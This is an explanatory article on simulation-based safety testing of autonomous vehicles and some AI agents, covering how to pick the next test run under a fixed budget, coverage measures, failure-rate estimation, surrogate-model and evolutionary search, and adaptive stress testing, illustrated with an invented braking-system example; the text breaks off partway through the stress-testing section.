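# Choosing the next simulation test under a finite budget, and deciding when the evidence supports a safety claim

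## What does a tester choose between when picking the next simulation run?

Simulation-based testing means running a vehicle, robot, controller or AI agent inside a computer model of its surroundings to check whether it does what its developers require. Developers rely on it because real trials are slow and expensive, and because nobody would stage some of them, such as a child running out from behind a van. A simulated run harms no one, but it still takes time. Testing how a car handles a single driving situation can take several minutes, while a test of ordinary software takes milliseconds or seconds (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2023, *Machine learning-based test selection for simulation-based testing of self-driving cars software*).

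The number of possible situations is practically unlimited, since a pedestrian's walking speed alone can take any value in a range. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which proves that every possible behaviour meets a requirement, from testing, which checks a finite selection. Testing is often the only practical option for a complex system, so someone has to choose which situations to test.

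### The parts of a test

The system under test is the vehicle, robot, controller or agent whose behaviour the tester is checking. A scenario is one fully specified situation for the simulator to run: the starting state, the environment settings and the behaviour of the other actors. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example, in which a car running the driving software Autoware Mini travels along a straight road and a pedestrian crosses in front of it. Three numbers define the scenario: the car's target speed, the distance at which the pedestrian sets off, and the pedestrian's speed.

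They ran this scenario in two simulators. In the detailed one, the software has to find the pedestrian in simulated laser-scanner readings. In the simple one, it receives the pedestrian's true position, and a run finishes about 1.8 times as fast. The same system can pass the scenario in one simulator and fail it in the other, so a result always depends on both the system and the simulator.

After each run the tester applies a pass/fail check, which the literature calls an oracle. A failure is a run in which the system violates a stated requirement. Most testers also compute a numerical safety margin, because a bare pass gives no hint of how near the car came to hitting anyone. Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*, use a score C that rises with danger:

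- C = −d, where d is the smallest distance in metres between the two road users, if they never touch;
- C = ½v, where v is their relative speed in metres per second at impact, if they collide.

A run with a gap of 1.5 metres scores −1.5, a gap of 0.2 metres scores −0.2, and a collision at 6 metres per second scores +3. Every collision therefore ranks above every near miss, and faster collisions rank above slower ones. A search program can use these scores to look for more severe runs, which it could not do if every run were recorded only as a pass.

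Requirements with several clauses need a more general margin. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes one called robustness, which is positive when a run satisfies the requirement and negative when it violates it. One of the survey's examples forbids two aircraft to be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at once. By the usual rule, the margin at any instant is the larger of (horizontal separation − 500) and (vertical separation − 100), and the margin for the whole flight is the lowest value this reaches. If the aircraft are 40 feet apart vertically, the margin is +100 when they are 600 feet apart horizontally and −50 when they are 450 feet apart. Corso and colleagues warn that the quantity with the larger numbers can dominate such a measure, as horizontal distance easily would here.

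Some systems have no margin to measure. A program that looks for a runway in a camera image either finds it or misses it, so the tester must choose the next run based only on which earlier runs passed and which failed.

Testers also group failures that share a behaviour or a cause into failure modes, which takes judgement. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) argue in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* that software has no uniquely identifiable set of faults, because two teams repairing the same program would change different things and so count different faults. When testers group failures by cause, the number of failure modes therefore also depends partly on who does the grouping.

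### A braking system and 300 runs

In an invented example, a company has built an automatic braking system for city cars, and its test team can do at most 300 simulated runs before the next software release. In every run the car approaches a pedestrian at 40 km/h with a second car close behind. The team varies four environment factors, each at three levels.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Light | day, dusk, night |
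| Rain | none, light, heavy |
| Hidden sight lines | open view, partly blocked, fully blocked until the pedestrian steps out |
| Pedestrian speed | slow walk, brisk walk, run |

That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. The budget covers each of them three times, with 57 runs left over. The 81 combinations are only a coarse sample of a continuous range of conditions, so the car might stop for a walker and a runner but still hit someone jogging at a speed in between.

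The team worries about three hazards, or potential sources of harm. The most serious is braking too late, or not at all, for a pedestrian in the car's path. The second most serious is braking without reason in traffic, which could cause the car behind to hit it. The least serious is braking much harder than necessary, which may bruise the occupants. A run fails if the car violates the requirement for any of these hazards.

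### The loop

The team could fix all 300 scenarios in advance. An adaptive tester instead uses earlier results to guide later choices. The tester chooses a run, executes it, updates beliefs about the system, then chooses again or stops.

A tester's beliefs can be rudimentary. Sorokin and colleagues start their braking test with 20 scenarios spread across the parameter ranges. Their program tends to choose the more dangerous ones as parents, then mixes and slightly alters their parameters to make new scenarios. It runs those and keeps the more promising scenarios for the next round, repeating the process for three hours. The surviving scenarios and their scores hold what the program has learned. Other testers fit a surrogate model, a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts the outcomes of runs not yet made.

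Pfeiffer, Kanevsky and Housel (2009), in *Mathematical Modeling for Optimal System Testing Under Fixed-Cost Constraint*, represent the tester's beliefs as probabilities. If b is the probability that some part of a system is defective, the tester's uncertainty about that part is its entropy, −b log₂ b − (1 − b) log₂(1 − b). This equals one bit at b = 0.5 and falls to zero as b approaches 0 or 1. A simple rule is to choose the next test that removes the most entropy per unit of cost. This rule can miss the best overall plan, but in their early simulations it gave good, if not optimal, results in many cases.

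The tester can also stop testing, either because the money has run out or because they judge that further runs would add little. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking three quantities over a recent stretch of runs: the growth of coverage, the number of new failure modes, and the width of the uncertainty interval around the estimated failure probability. Testing ends only when all three are small. They can become small at very different times because they track different kinds of knowledge.

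### Four aims for run 61

Suppose the braking team has tried 60 of the 81 combinations once each. The car passed 59 times. In the other run, at night in heavy rain with a fully blocked view, it struck a running pedestrian at 6 metres per second. The team must now choose run 61.

If the aim is coverage, the team picks any of the 21 untried combinations, such as daylight, heavy rain, an open view and a slow walker. Coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions or behaviours that the runs have exercised. The new run raises it from 60/81 to 61/81 whether the car passes or fails, while repeating the failing scenario would leave it unchanged. The result is a map of which conditions have been tried and which have not.

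Discovery means finding a failure mode not seen before. The team might test a wet road at night with an open view, because reflections might trigger braking while the pedestrian is still far from the car's path. The output is a list of distinct failures, each with a scenario that engineers can replay. Twenty more collisions in the same dark downpour would add no new failure mode. Javanmardi and colleagues make the related complaint that most studies in their field search for the single most dangerous scenario and so cannot give a comprehensive picture of the vehicle's safety. Cui and colleagues warn that when a search finds many failures but has poor coverage, those failures may reflect one narrow type.

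For isolation, the team reruns the collision without rain, keeping the darkness, the blocked view and the runner. If the car now stops in time, and does so again on a repeat, rain is part of the explanation. Isolation here means narrowing down the conditions that produce a known failure and finding where its boundary lies. The whole braking system runs every time, so this is different from testing a component by itself. It also differs from the diagnostic testing that Pfeiffer and colleagues model, where a mechanic with a broken car wants to know whether to replace the alternator. Isolation produces a statement such as "the car fails at night with a blocked view once rain exceeds a certain intensity", and passing runs close to the boundary support that statement as much as failing runs do.

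A tester looking for a boundary on a limited budget must choose between trying more points and sampling each point more. *Where Does Balance Break?* (2026), a study of video-game testing with a limited number of simulations, explains why both are needed. A boundary can bend, so the tester has to probe it from several sides, which takes more points, but reliable judgements take more samples at each point. The study proposes screening many points coarsely and saving the detailed work for those that seem to lie near the boundary.

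The fourth aim is to estimate the failure rate, the probability of failure per run under the operating distribution, and to give an uncertainty interval for it. The operating distribution describes how often each kind of situation is expected to occur in real use. In the simplest method, the team draws run 61 at random from this distribution. It will probably get a dry day, an open view and someone walking, a combination that the car has already passed. This run is nearly useless for the other three aims, but it suits a rate estimate because the failure rate depends on how often ordinary situations occur.

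Random draws, in turn, are likely to miss a rare failure. If the fatal combination made up one in 2,000 real encounters and the team used all 300 runs on random draws, it would have only about a 14 percent chance of seeing that combination at least once.

### How badly one aim can serve another

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) measured the conflict in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. Their method chooses runs by three rules: explore where the surrogate model is uncertain, refine the predicted boundary between passing and failing, and sample likely situations inside the predicted failure region. They tested the rules individually and together on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions and a known failure probability. Each version had 90 runs, and they repeated the trial with five random seeds.

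| Rule for choosing runs | Runs that failed | Coverage of the input space (0 to 1) | Error in estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4.4% | 0.233 | 4.4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 41.1% | 0.056 | 93.7% |
| Failure sampling only | 70.7% | 0.066 | 21.7% |
| All three, 30 runs each | 29.8% | 0.138 | 3.6% |

Failure sampling produced sixteen times as many failures as exploration but covered far less of the space. Boundary refinement gave the worst probability estimate; Moss and colleagues observe that without exploration it tends to exploit a single failure mode. The mixture gave the smallest error, but exploration alone came so close that five seeds are too few to tell which is better. This pattern is expected from the definitions, but the sizes of the gaps will differ outside this two-dimensional toy problem.

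In their practical case, they tested a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous aircraft, and 571 of 999 chosen runs failed, or 57 percent. They estimated the failure probability over the assumed distribution of landing approaches at about 0.6 percent, so random draws from that distribution would have produced around six failures in the same number of runs. The 57 percent describes how well the method finds failures, and quoting it as the detector's failure rate would overstate that rate by a factor of about a hundred.

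The distinction between hunting for failures and measuring reliability is much older than automated driving. Frankl and colleagues called the first debug testing and the second operational testing, in which the tester gives software the same mix of inputs it will meet in use and watches for failures. They noted that debug testing gives no technically defensible estimate of the resulting reliability. It also doesn't always improve the software more than operational testing does. In their mathematical models, the method that finds failures most readily leaves some programs less reliable after repair, because it finds trivial problems that users would almost never meet. But they weighed a bug only by how often it causes failure, not by how much harm it does. The braking team has to consider harm too, because a rare collision with a pedestrian may deserve more runs than a common hard stop.

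### The three tasks in Corso's survey

Corso and colleagues divide the field differently, into three tasks. They write x for a sequence of disturbances (sensor noise, weather, the movements of other road users) and p(x) for its likelihood in the real environment.

1. Falsification: find any x that makes the system violate the safety requirement.
2. Most-likely failure analysis: among all x that cause a violation, find the one with the largest p(x).
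3. Failure probability estimation: compute the probability of a violation when x follows the distribution p.

Researchers still use this division. Sitorus and colleagues use it in their 2026 work on ship collision avoidance, and *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, includes falsification and failure probability estimation among its main topics. Three of the survey's authors also co-wrote the textbook.

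Failure probability estimation is another name for estimating the failure rate. Falsification is most similar to discovery, but it is complete after one counterexample, whereas a tester pursuing discovery wants the next failure to differ from the last. Most-likely failure analysis uses the operating distribution to find the most likely failure, regardless of severity. If the braking system also failed at dusk in light rain, and drivers met those conditions more often than the midnight downpour, the dusk failure would come first, even if it were only a needlessly hard stop.

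The survey treats coverage mainly as a way to decide when testing is complete and as an aid to the search. It does not treat isolation as a separate task, although Corso and colleagues mention that falsification can help find regions where a system operates safely. This omission matters to a team repairing a braking system, because an engineer can rarely determine from one counterexample which of four conditions mattered.

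Moss and colleagues argue that estimating the failure probability well also accomplishes the other two tasks, because it requires learning where the failures lie, and the likeliest failure can then be identified. Their own method partly supports this, but it assigns a third of its runs to each of three rules, so the tester has still divided the budget between aims, only in advance.

A falsification search that finds no failures leaves the tester unsure whether the system is safe. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation*, a plain-language companion to the survey, lists how confident anyone can be in that case as an open problem. That confidence depends first on which scenarios the search has tested.

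## What does environment coverage measure, and what does it show?

The braking team's 60 runs scored 60/81 against its list of 81 combinations, and would have scored differently against a different list. Testers mostly use four kinds of list: bins of operating conditions, combinations of several factors, regions of a continuous parameter space, and behaviours that occurred during the runs.

### Bins and combinations

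The simplest method divides each factor into intervals, called bins, and counts the bins that contain at least one run. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) does this for simulated encounters between a car and a pedestrian or cyclist. Its more than 1,000 scenarios covered 100 percent of the bins for each factor: 7 for the car's speed, 5 for the other road user's speed, 8 for the approach angle and 9 for the initial distance.

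Nine runs could have achieved the same score, because each run fills one bin per factor and the factor with the most bins has nine. If the tester instead counts joint bins, one for each combination of the four factors' bins, there are 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 = 2,520, and 1,000 runs can fill at most 40 percent of them.

Combinatorial testing takes a middle course. A t-way combination fixes the levels of t factors, such as "night and heavy rain" for t = 2, and t-way coverage is the share of these combinations that appear in at least one run. A set of runs that includes every t-way combination is called a covering array. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that must work with three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases. The program has 34 valid configurations,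 but nine tests cover every valid pair of levels.

The braking team can also cover every pair with nine runs. Four factors make six pairs of factors, each with 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of levels, for a total of 54. Each run contains six of these pairs, so nine runs can cover all 54 only if they never repeat one. This set does that:

| Run | Light | Rain | Sight lines | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | none | open | slow walk |
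| 2 | day | light | partly blocked | run |
| 3 | day | heavy | fully blocked | brisk walk |
| 4 | dusk | none | partly blocked | brisk walk |
| 5 | dusk | light | fully blocked | slow walk |
| 6 | dusk | heavy | open | run |
| 7 | night | none | fully blocked | run |
| 8 | night | light | open | brisk walk |
| 9 | night | heavy | partly blocked | slow walk |

Any three factors have 27 triples of levels, and nine runs can include at most nine of them. Suppose the car fails exactly when it is night, the rain is heavy and the view is fully blocked. The table has night with heavy rain (run 9), night with a blocked view (run 7) and heavy rain with a blocked view (run 3), but no run has all three, so the car would pass every run. If a failure needs one particular triple and the team has no idea which, the nine runs have a one-in-three chance of including it. If it needs particular levels of all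 four factors, the chance falls to one in nine.

Twenty-seven well-chosen runs would cover every triple, but this team has enough budget to run all 81 combinations. The method is more useful when there are many factors. Ten factors at three levels each make 59,049 combinations, yet fewer than twenty runs can cover every pair.

The right value of t depends on how many conditions must combine to cause a typical failure. Qin and colleagues cite older studies of fault reports in which two-way testing could detect over 70 percent of faults, three-way testing about 90 percent, and six-way testing nearly all. These percentages may not hold for driving, because the reports came from software projects and a collision can also depend on timing that no list of levels captures.

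*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines two-way or three-way covering arrays with extra scenarios at the boundaries. It also recommends that bins follow known orderings of difficulty, for example that a slippery road is never easier than a dry one. A pass at the most slippery end of a bin is evidence about the rest of the bin only if such an ordering holds.

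### Continuous spaces and behaviours

A tester can also measure coverage by how far apart the runs lie, without drawing bins. One measure is the greatest distance from any possible scenario to the nearest one tested. If pedestrians move at 1 to 4 metres per second and the team has tried 1, 2 and 4, the greatest distance is 1 metre per second, for a jogger at 3. Adding a run at 3 halves it. The number of runs needed grows quickly, since halving the spacing in four factors at once takes roughly sixteen times as many.

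Neelofar and Aleti (2023), in *Towards Reliable AI*, measure coverage as an area. They pick the scenario features that best separate failing runs from passing ones, then project the scenarios onto a flat map on which those features change as steadily as possible. They outline the dense clusters of tested scenarios and draw an outer boundary around all the feature combinations that could plausibly occur. Coverage is the area inside the cluster outlines as a percentage of the area inside the outer boundary. A new scenario that closely resembles an old one lands almost on top of it, so it adds no coverage.

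Behavioural coverage counts what the system did. *Prunario* (Kim, So and Oh, 2026) reduces each simulated drive to a short sequence, such as "start, go straight, go straight while close to a stationary vehicle, turn left, stop". Drives on different streets count as the same behaviour if their sequences match. For language-model agents, *AgentAssay* (2026) defines tool coverage as the fraction of available tools the agent called in testing, so an agent that used three of its ten tools scores 0.30.

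Behaviour is harder to plan for than weather, because the braking team can choose a dark road but must run the test to learn whether the car stops late.

### Requested, realised and valid coverage

Some simulators make even the weather uncertain. A world model generates the surroundings as the car drives, including the other vehicles and the camera images, and it may not produce what the tester asked for. Cui and colleagues give the example of a request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night that yields a daytime run with only vehicles. Their method, WM-Cov, therefore keeps three sets of bins: those the tester requested (Ω_req), those that occurred in the runs (Ω_real), and those supported by valid runs (Ω_valid). A valid run is neither a duplicate nor a simulator artefact, meaning an apparent failure that the simulator caused. From these sets they calculate three ratios:

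- C_req→real = |Ω_real ∩ Ω_req| / |Ω_req|, the share of requested bins that occurred;
- C_real→valid = |Ω_valid| / |Ω_real|, the share of bins that occurred and have valid evidence;
- C_valid = |Ω_valid ∩ Ω_req| / |Ω_req|, the share of requested bins with valid evidence.

Suppose a team requests ten bins. The simulator produces eight of them and one that nobody requested, and valid runs support only six bins, all of them requested. The simulator has then produced 8/10 = 0.8 of the requested bins, and valid runs support 6/9 = 0.67 of the produced bins and 6/10 = 0.6 of the requested bins. If the team counted every requested bin as covered, it would report 100 percent coverage.

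To choose among candidate runs, WM-Cov gives each run τ a score that depends on the set T already selected:

s(τ|T) = β_r R + β_q Q + β_c ΔC_valid − β_m M − β_a A

R is the danger in the run, Q its realism, ΔC_valid the valid coverage it would add, M its overlap with runs already selected, and A the risk that it is an artefact. The tester sets the weights, β. The program takes the highest-scoring run, updates the scores and repeats. The weights matter because one new bin out of fifty adds only 0.02 to coverage, while danger and realism each range from 0 to 1. With equal weights, coverage would hardly affect the choice.

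The researchers compared this score with simpler rules on 1,219 simulated traffic events, 690 of which they had labelled as artefacts. Each rule selected 100 events.

| Selection rule | Coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.236 | 15 | 55 |
| Most dangerous first | 0.092 | 100 | 0 |
| Coverage only | 0.243 | 17 | 58 |
| WM-Cov | 0.229 | 99 | 0 |

Choosing for coverage alone worked hardly better than choosing at random, even on coverage, and more than half of its selections were worthless as evidence. WM-Cov kept most of the coverage and found almost as many valid failures as the rule that selected only for danger. Part of its advantage comes from the set-up. The score penalises artefacts, and the simulator had already executed these events, so the program could use information that a tester would normally get only after running the test. In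 a check of 141 labels, Cui and colleagues found perfect precision and recall for artefacts but only 41 percent exact agreement overall, mainly because of disagreements over which failures were duplicates.

For each of the three quantities in WM-Cov's stopping rule, the tester sets a tolerance ε. With n runs so far and a recent stretch of w runs, the conditions are:

- ΔC_valid(n, w) < ε_c for the growth of valid coverage;
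- ΔF_valid(n, w) < ε_f for new valid failure modes;
- width(p̂_fail(n)) < ε_p for the uncertainty interval.

The rule also requires a low artefact rate and no unresolved gap in any required bin. The last condition matters because a simulator that keeps producing similar runs will make the first two measures level off even if other failures exist. Estimating how many failure modes remain unseen takes separate methods.

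Cui and colleagues demonstrated a stopping rule on a pool of runs they constructed to resemble a world model's output. WM-Cov stopped after 66 runs and selected no artefacts, while coverage-only selection stopped after 109 and selected some. The rule in this demonstration tracked coverage, new failure modes and artefacts, but not the width of the interval, so the 66 runs don't indicate how many a failure-rate claim would need.

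They also tried the accounting on DriveArena, a simulator that generates camera images for the driving software. They tested two driving programs, UniAD and VAD, using two run lengths and six descriptions of conditions, such as foggy dawn with cyclists. They requested 15 runs of each combination, 360 in total, which produced 304 complete runs and 56 partial ones.

| Driving program | 5-second runs completed | 7.5-second runs completed |
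|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 84 of 90 | 58 of 90 |
| VAD | 90 of 90 | 72 of 90 |

In one set of 15 UniAD requests, for ordinary cloudy weather over 7.5 seconds, the simulator left files behind but the driving program never responded. Counting requests would have credited UniAD with 15 cloudy drives it never made. Another 80 requests on different routes produced 74 complete runs. These figures measure how often the simulator and driving program together finished a run. Cui and colleagues do not use them to rank the safety of the two driving programs or to judge the realism of the images.

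### Dropping runs that repeat earlier ones

A tester short of time can skip a run that would exercise nothing new. *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) cautiously cut recorded drives by over 34 percent this way and still found almost all the faults the researchers had planted.

In *Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization for Efficient Testing in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Ali, Stocco and colleagues (2026) cut a much larger share of their tests. They wanted to retest a lane-keeping program without repeating all 32,580 simulated roads in their collection. They split each road into straights, left curves and right curves, then grouped sections with similar shapes and similar driving data from earlier runs, such as how much the steering varied and how far the car strayed from its path. They picked up to three representative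 sections from each group and kept the roads that contained them.

This removed 89 percent of the roads. In the 35 batches with at least one failure, the remaining roads included 73 percent of the failing ones on average, although the paper's abstract gives 79 percent. Ali and colleagues report that a random selection of the same size would find under half a percent of failures, which can't be right. In one batch they kept 147 of 973 roads, and a random 147 should contain about 15 percent of the failures. Their method kept 45 percent, three times as many as expected by chance. In the thirteen batches from one road generator, it kept about 61 percent of the failures, compared with roughly 4 percent expected by chance.

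In the thirteen batches from another generator, grouping roads by shape alone did no better than random selection. It selected an average of 170 roads out of about 960, or 18 percent, and those roads contained 18 percent of the failures. With driving data added, the method selected 185 roads and found 82 percent of the failures. That data came from earlier drives by the same program, so a road where the car had already strayed badly would tend to stand out. When Ali and colleagues ran a second lane-keeping program with a different design on the selected roads, the two programs' failures overlapped by only 34 percent.

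Kim and colleagues try to identify scenarios that would repeat earlier driving behaviour before running them. Their tool takes the planned route from the driving software and uses a statistical model, trained on previous runs, to predict the car's speed along it. It converts the prediction into a behaviour sequence and discards the scenario if an earlier drive began the same way. Prediction and training take about 13 seconds, while an average simulation takes more than five minutes.

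Kim and colleagues tested the driving software Autoware in eight-hour sessions on four maps, with three repeats. About 48 percent of Prunario's runs showed a distinct behaviour, against 5 to 8 percent for three rival tools. ScenarioFuzz, the best rival, ran 127 scenarios per session to Prunario's 49 but produced less than half as many distinct ones. In total, Prunario found 73 distinct violations, while the rivals found 23, 7 and none. Prunario had an advantage here because the rivals had no access to the planned route, and because distinct violations were counted by the same sequences that Prunario uses for pruning.

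A fairer comparison is between versions of the same tool. It found 41 distinct violations with no advance pruning, 50 when it pruned scenarios whose written settings looked alike, and 73 when it pruned by predicted behaviour.

Pruning also throws away good tests. In a check against executed runs, 27 percent of the scenarios Prunario discarded would have shown something new. Kim and colleagues attribute 44 percent of Prunario's mistakes to Autoware, which may unexpectedly stop or break a rule even when the drive otherwise goes as predicted.

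### What full coverage leaves out

Suppose the braking team runs all 81 combinations and the car passes every one. Coverage is 100 percent, but every run included a pedestrian and had the car travelling at 40 km/h. The team still doesn't know whether the car brakes for a shadow on an empty road, or whether it can stop from 60 km/h. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) distinguishes coverage of scenarios from coverage of requirements. By checking coverage against a list of requirements, the team would see that it also needs tests for unnecessary braking.

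The choice of factors can hide whole classes of failure. In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) point out that most tests put one autonomous vehicle among scripted traffic. These tests miss behaviour that arises when several autonomous vehicles react to each other, and filling more bins for rain or light would not reveal these interactions.

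Nobody has a settled method for choosing the list. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeats the criticism that combinatorial testing and similar methods offer no systematic way to decide which coverage is meaningful. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports interviews with practitioners at several companies, none of whom described an established method for deciding when scenario coverage is sufficient.

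A covered bin can also contain a failure that the run missed. The tester may have picked an easy point in the bin, or the system may behave differently on a repeat. If the car hits the pedestrian in one run out of ten under some combination, it will pass three repeats in a row 73 percent of the time. *AgentAssay* acknowledges a similar weakness in tool coverage, where one trivial call to a tool counts as much as calls with many different inputs, and adds a separate measure for the variety of inputs.

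Coverage can still show what nobody has tested, which a count of failures can't. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined the tests for agent harnesses, the ordinary program code that carries out a language model's tool calls and returns the results. It looked at points where the code branches depending on the model's output, and counted a point as fully covered if the tests exercised every outcome. The tests fully covered 63 of 165 points in code that handles tool actions, but only 9 of 51 in code that recovers from errors. A developer who saw no failures in error recovery might have taken that as evidence that it worked, even though most of its branch points weren't fully tested.

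Such gaps can remain even after extensive random testing. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) observes that randomly chosen routes are unlikely to cover roundabouts well, because roundabouts are rare on the map. A tester who checks coverage can see the gap and send the car to a roundabout. A surrogate model can also predict results for untried combinations, but a prediction doesn't count as coverage.

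### Does higher coverage find more failures?

For ordinary software, coverage seems to predict fault detection, at least when it measures combinations of settings. Qin and colleagues compared coverage measures with fault detection across 295,624 test suites for eight open-source projects. They conclude that value combination coverage, which counts the combinations of setting values a suite includes, is a valid predictor of how many faults the suite finds. They also caution that a suite's own properties can substantially affect how well such measures work.

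The evidence from driving is weaker. Neelofar and Aleti drew 30 sets of 2,500 scenarios from each of two collections and compared their area measures with the number of failures. The coverage percentage correlated only moderately with failures, and the correlation was not statistically significant. One measure, the area occupied by failing scenarios, correlated strongly in both collections, but a tester can calculate it only after finding the failures. The experiment's design may also have made a correlation with coverage hard to detect. Neelofar and Aleti varied the share of failing scenarios from 5 to 75 percent but kept every set the same size, so the sets may not have differed much in how widely they spread.

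Measures that include the system's behaviour look more promising. Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, track causal relationships between the scenario, the car's motion commands and the resulting violations. Their tool covered 12.9 such relationships on average, against 6.8 for the best competing tool, and found 98.4 distinct violations against 42.4. But the tools also search differently, which may explain some of the extra violations. An experiment that varied coverage while holding the search method and number of runs fixed would separate the two effects.

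More coverage also doesn't help if no check detects the failures it reaches. *FLARE* (2026) compared its own tool with three others on systems of several cooperating language-model agents. One of these, LLM-Fuzzer, achieved significantly more coverage than the other two on most measures. Yet across six types of failure, including agents speaking in the wrong order and agents omitting a required tool call, LLM-Fuzzer found no failures and FLARE found 41. A likely reason is that a general-purpose fuzzer, a program that runs software on many varied inputs, mainly detects crashes, and an agent can speak out of turn without causing one.

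## How do adaptive methods search for new failures?

A coverage map only shows the braking team which scenarios it has not tried. Adaptive methods use the results so far to guess which of those is most likely to end in a collision. Some fit a surrogate model to the safety margins, while others create new scenarios by altering or combining the most dangerous ones already found.

### Predicting margins with a Gaussian process

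A Gaussian process is a surrogate model that gives each untested scenario a predicted margin μ and a standard deviation σ that measures how uncertain the prediction is. It assumes that similar scenarios have similar margins. Many engineers call it kriging, after the mining engineer Danie Krige, who used an early version to estimate ore grades between boreholes.

In the braking example, let the margin be the danger score C with its sign reversed: gaps count as positive and collisions as negative, so a margin of zero or less is a failure. Before the first run, the team guesses that margins average 3 metres with a standard deviation of 3. The model also needs a correlation ρ between any two scenarios. A common choice is

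ρ = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between the scenarios and ℓ is a length scale that the team sets or estimates from the runs. After one run with margin y, the prediction for a scenario at distance d is

μ = 3 + ρ(y − 3) and σ = 3√(1 − ρ²).

Suppose only the rain varies, ℓ is 15 millimetres per hour, and the car has passed once, in rain of 10 mm/h, with a gap of 0.2 metres. At 10.5 mm/h, ρ is 0.9994, so the predicted margin is 0.2 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1. At 60 mm/h, ρ is close to zero, so the prediction is close to the starting guess of 3 metres with a standard deviation of 3. The formula doesn't account for heavier rain usually making braking harder, though the team could add that. With more runs, the same calculation uses the correlations among all of them, and nearby results generally count for more than distant ones.

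The model treats each unknown margin as normally distributed, so the probability of failure is Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is Φ(−2), or about 2 percent, for the scenario at 10.5 mm/h and Φ(−1), or about 16 percent, for the one at 60 mm/h. A team that always ran the scenario with the lowest predicted margin would choose the 10.5 mm/h scenario, even though the other is about seven times as likely to fail.

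An acquisition function turns μ and σ into a score for each candidate. The full procedure is a loop:

1. Run a small set of scenarios spread across the parameter ranges.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to their margins.
3. Predict μ and σ for many untested scenarios.
4. Score these with the acquisition function and run the best one.
5. Add the result, refit the model and repeat until the budget runs out.

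One acquisition function is the failure probability. Another is the lower bound μ − 2σ, and the tester runs the scenario where it is smallest. A third is expected improvement, the average amount by which a run would fall below the lowest margin so far, counting zero when it doesn't.

| Rain | μ | σ | Failure probability | μ − 2σ | Expected improvement on 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 mm/h | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2% | 0.0 | 0.04 |
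| 60 mm/h | 3 | 3 | 16% | −3.0 | 0.28 |

All three rules choose the heavier rain here, but they can disagree once the search has found a collision. Suppose the car hits the pedestrian at 2 metres per second in the 60 mm/h run, a margin of −1. For an almost identical scenario, the model now predicts a margin of −1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. That scenario is nearly certain to fail, so a tester who chooses by failure probability would run it, and then run its neighbour. The other two rules favour regions where the model still has only its initial prediction. The lower bound is −3 there, compared with −1.2 for the near-identical scenario, and the expected improvement is 0.13, compared with 0.04.

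A Gaussian process suits a test with a few factors and a margin that changes smoothly. It works less well when the margin jumps, for example when the camera software suddenly loses the pedestrian. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) add in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* that search methods of this kind become inefficient when scenarios have many parameters, so they use a neural network instead. They train it on the failures of a stand-in agent and, when there are enough runs, retrain it at intervals on results from the agent being tested.

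With a fixed probability ε, their acquisition rule picks the next test at random from the operating distribution, whatever the network predicts. Otherwise, the program keeps drawing scenarios until it gets one whose predicted failure probability exceeds a threshold. Yang and colleagues point out that the random tests guarantee full coverage of the failures eventually, even if the network is wrong about them. This can take a long time, though. With ε at 0.1, the braking team would run about 30 random tests in 300 runs, and if the network had missed a failure that occurs once in 2,000 encounters, those tests would have a 1.5 percent chance of finding it.

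### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search, which the SimFusion team used for its braking test, can work without a statistical model. It builds each round's scenarios, called the population, from the more dangerous ones found so far. For example, if the vehicle nearly hit a runner in moderate rain in one scenario and a walker in a downpour in another, a new scenario may combine the runner with the downpour.

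John Holland popularised genetic algorithms, the best-known form of this search, in the 1970s. In 2002 Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that optimises several objectives at once. By 2016 researchers were using it to test driver-assistance systems.

Each child requires a simulation, so a population of 20 uses up 300 runs in 15 rounds. Testers can save runs by scoring the children with a surrogate model and simulating only the most promising.

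### Adaptive stress testing

Some failures depend on a sequence of events, such as a pedestrian who hesitates, steps back and then runs. Adaptive stress testing treats the choice of that sequence as a game for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each time step the program chooses a disturbance, the simulator moves forward, and the program receives a reward. Corso and colleagues give the scheme, which as a reward reads:

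- 0 if the system has failed;
- −λ, a large penalty, if the run ends without a failure;
- log p(x | s) at every other step, where p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in situation s.

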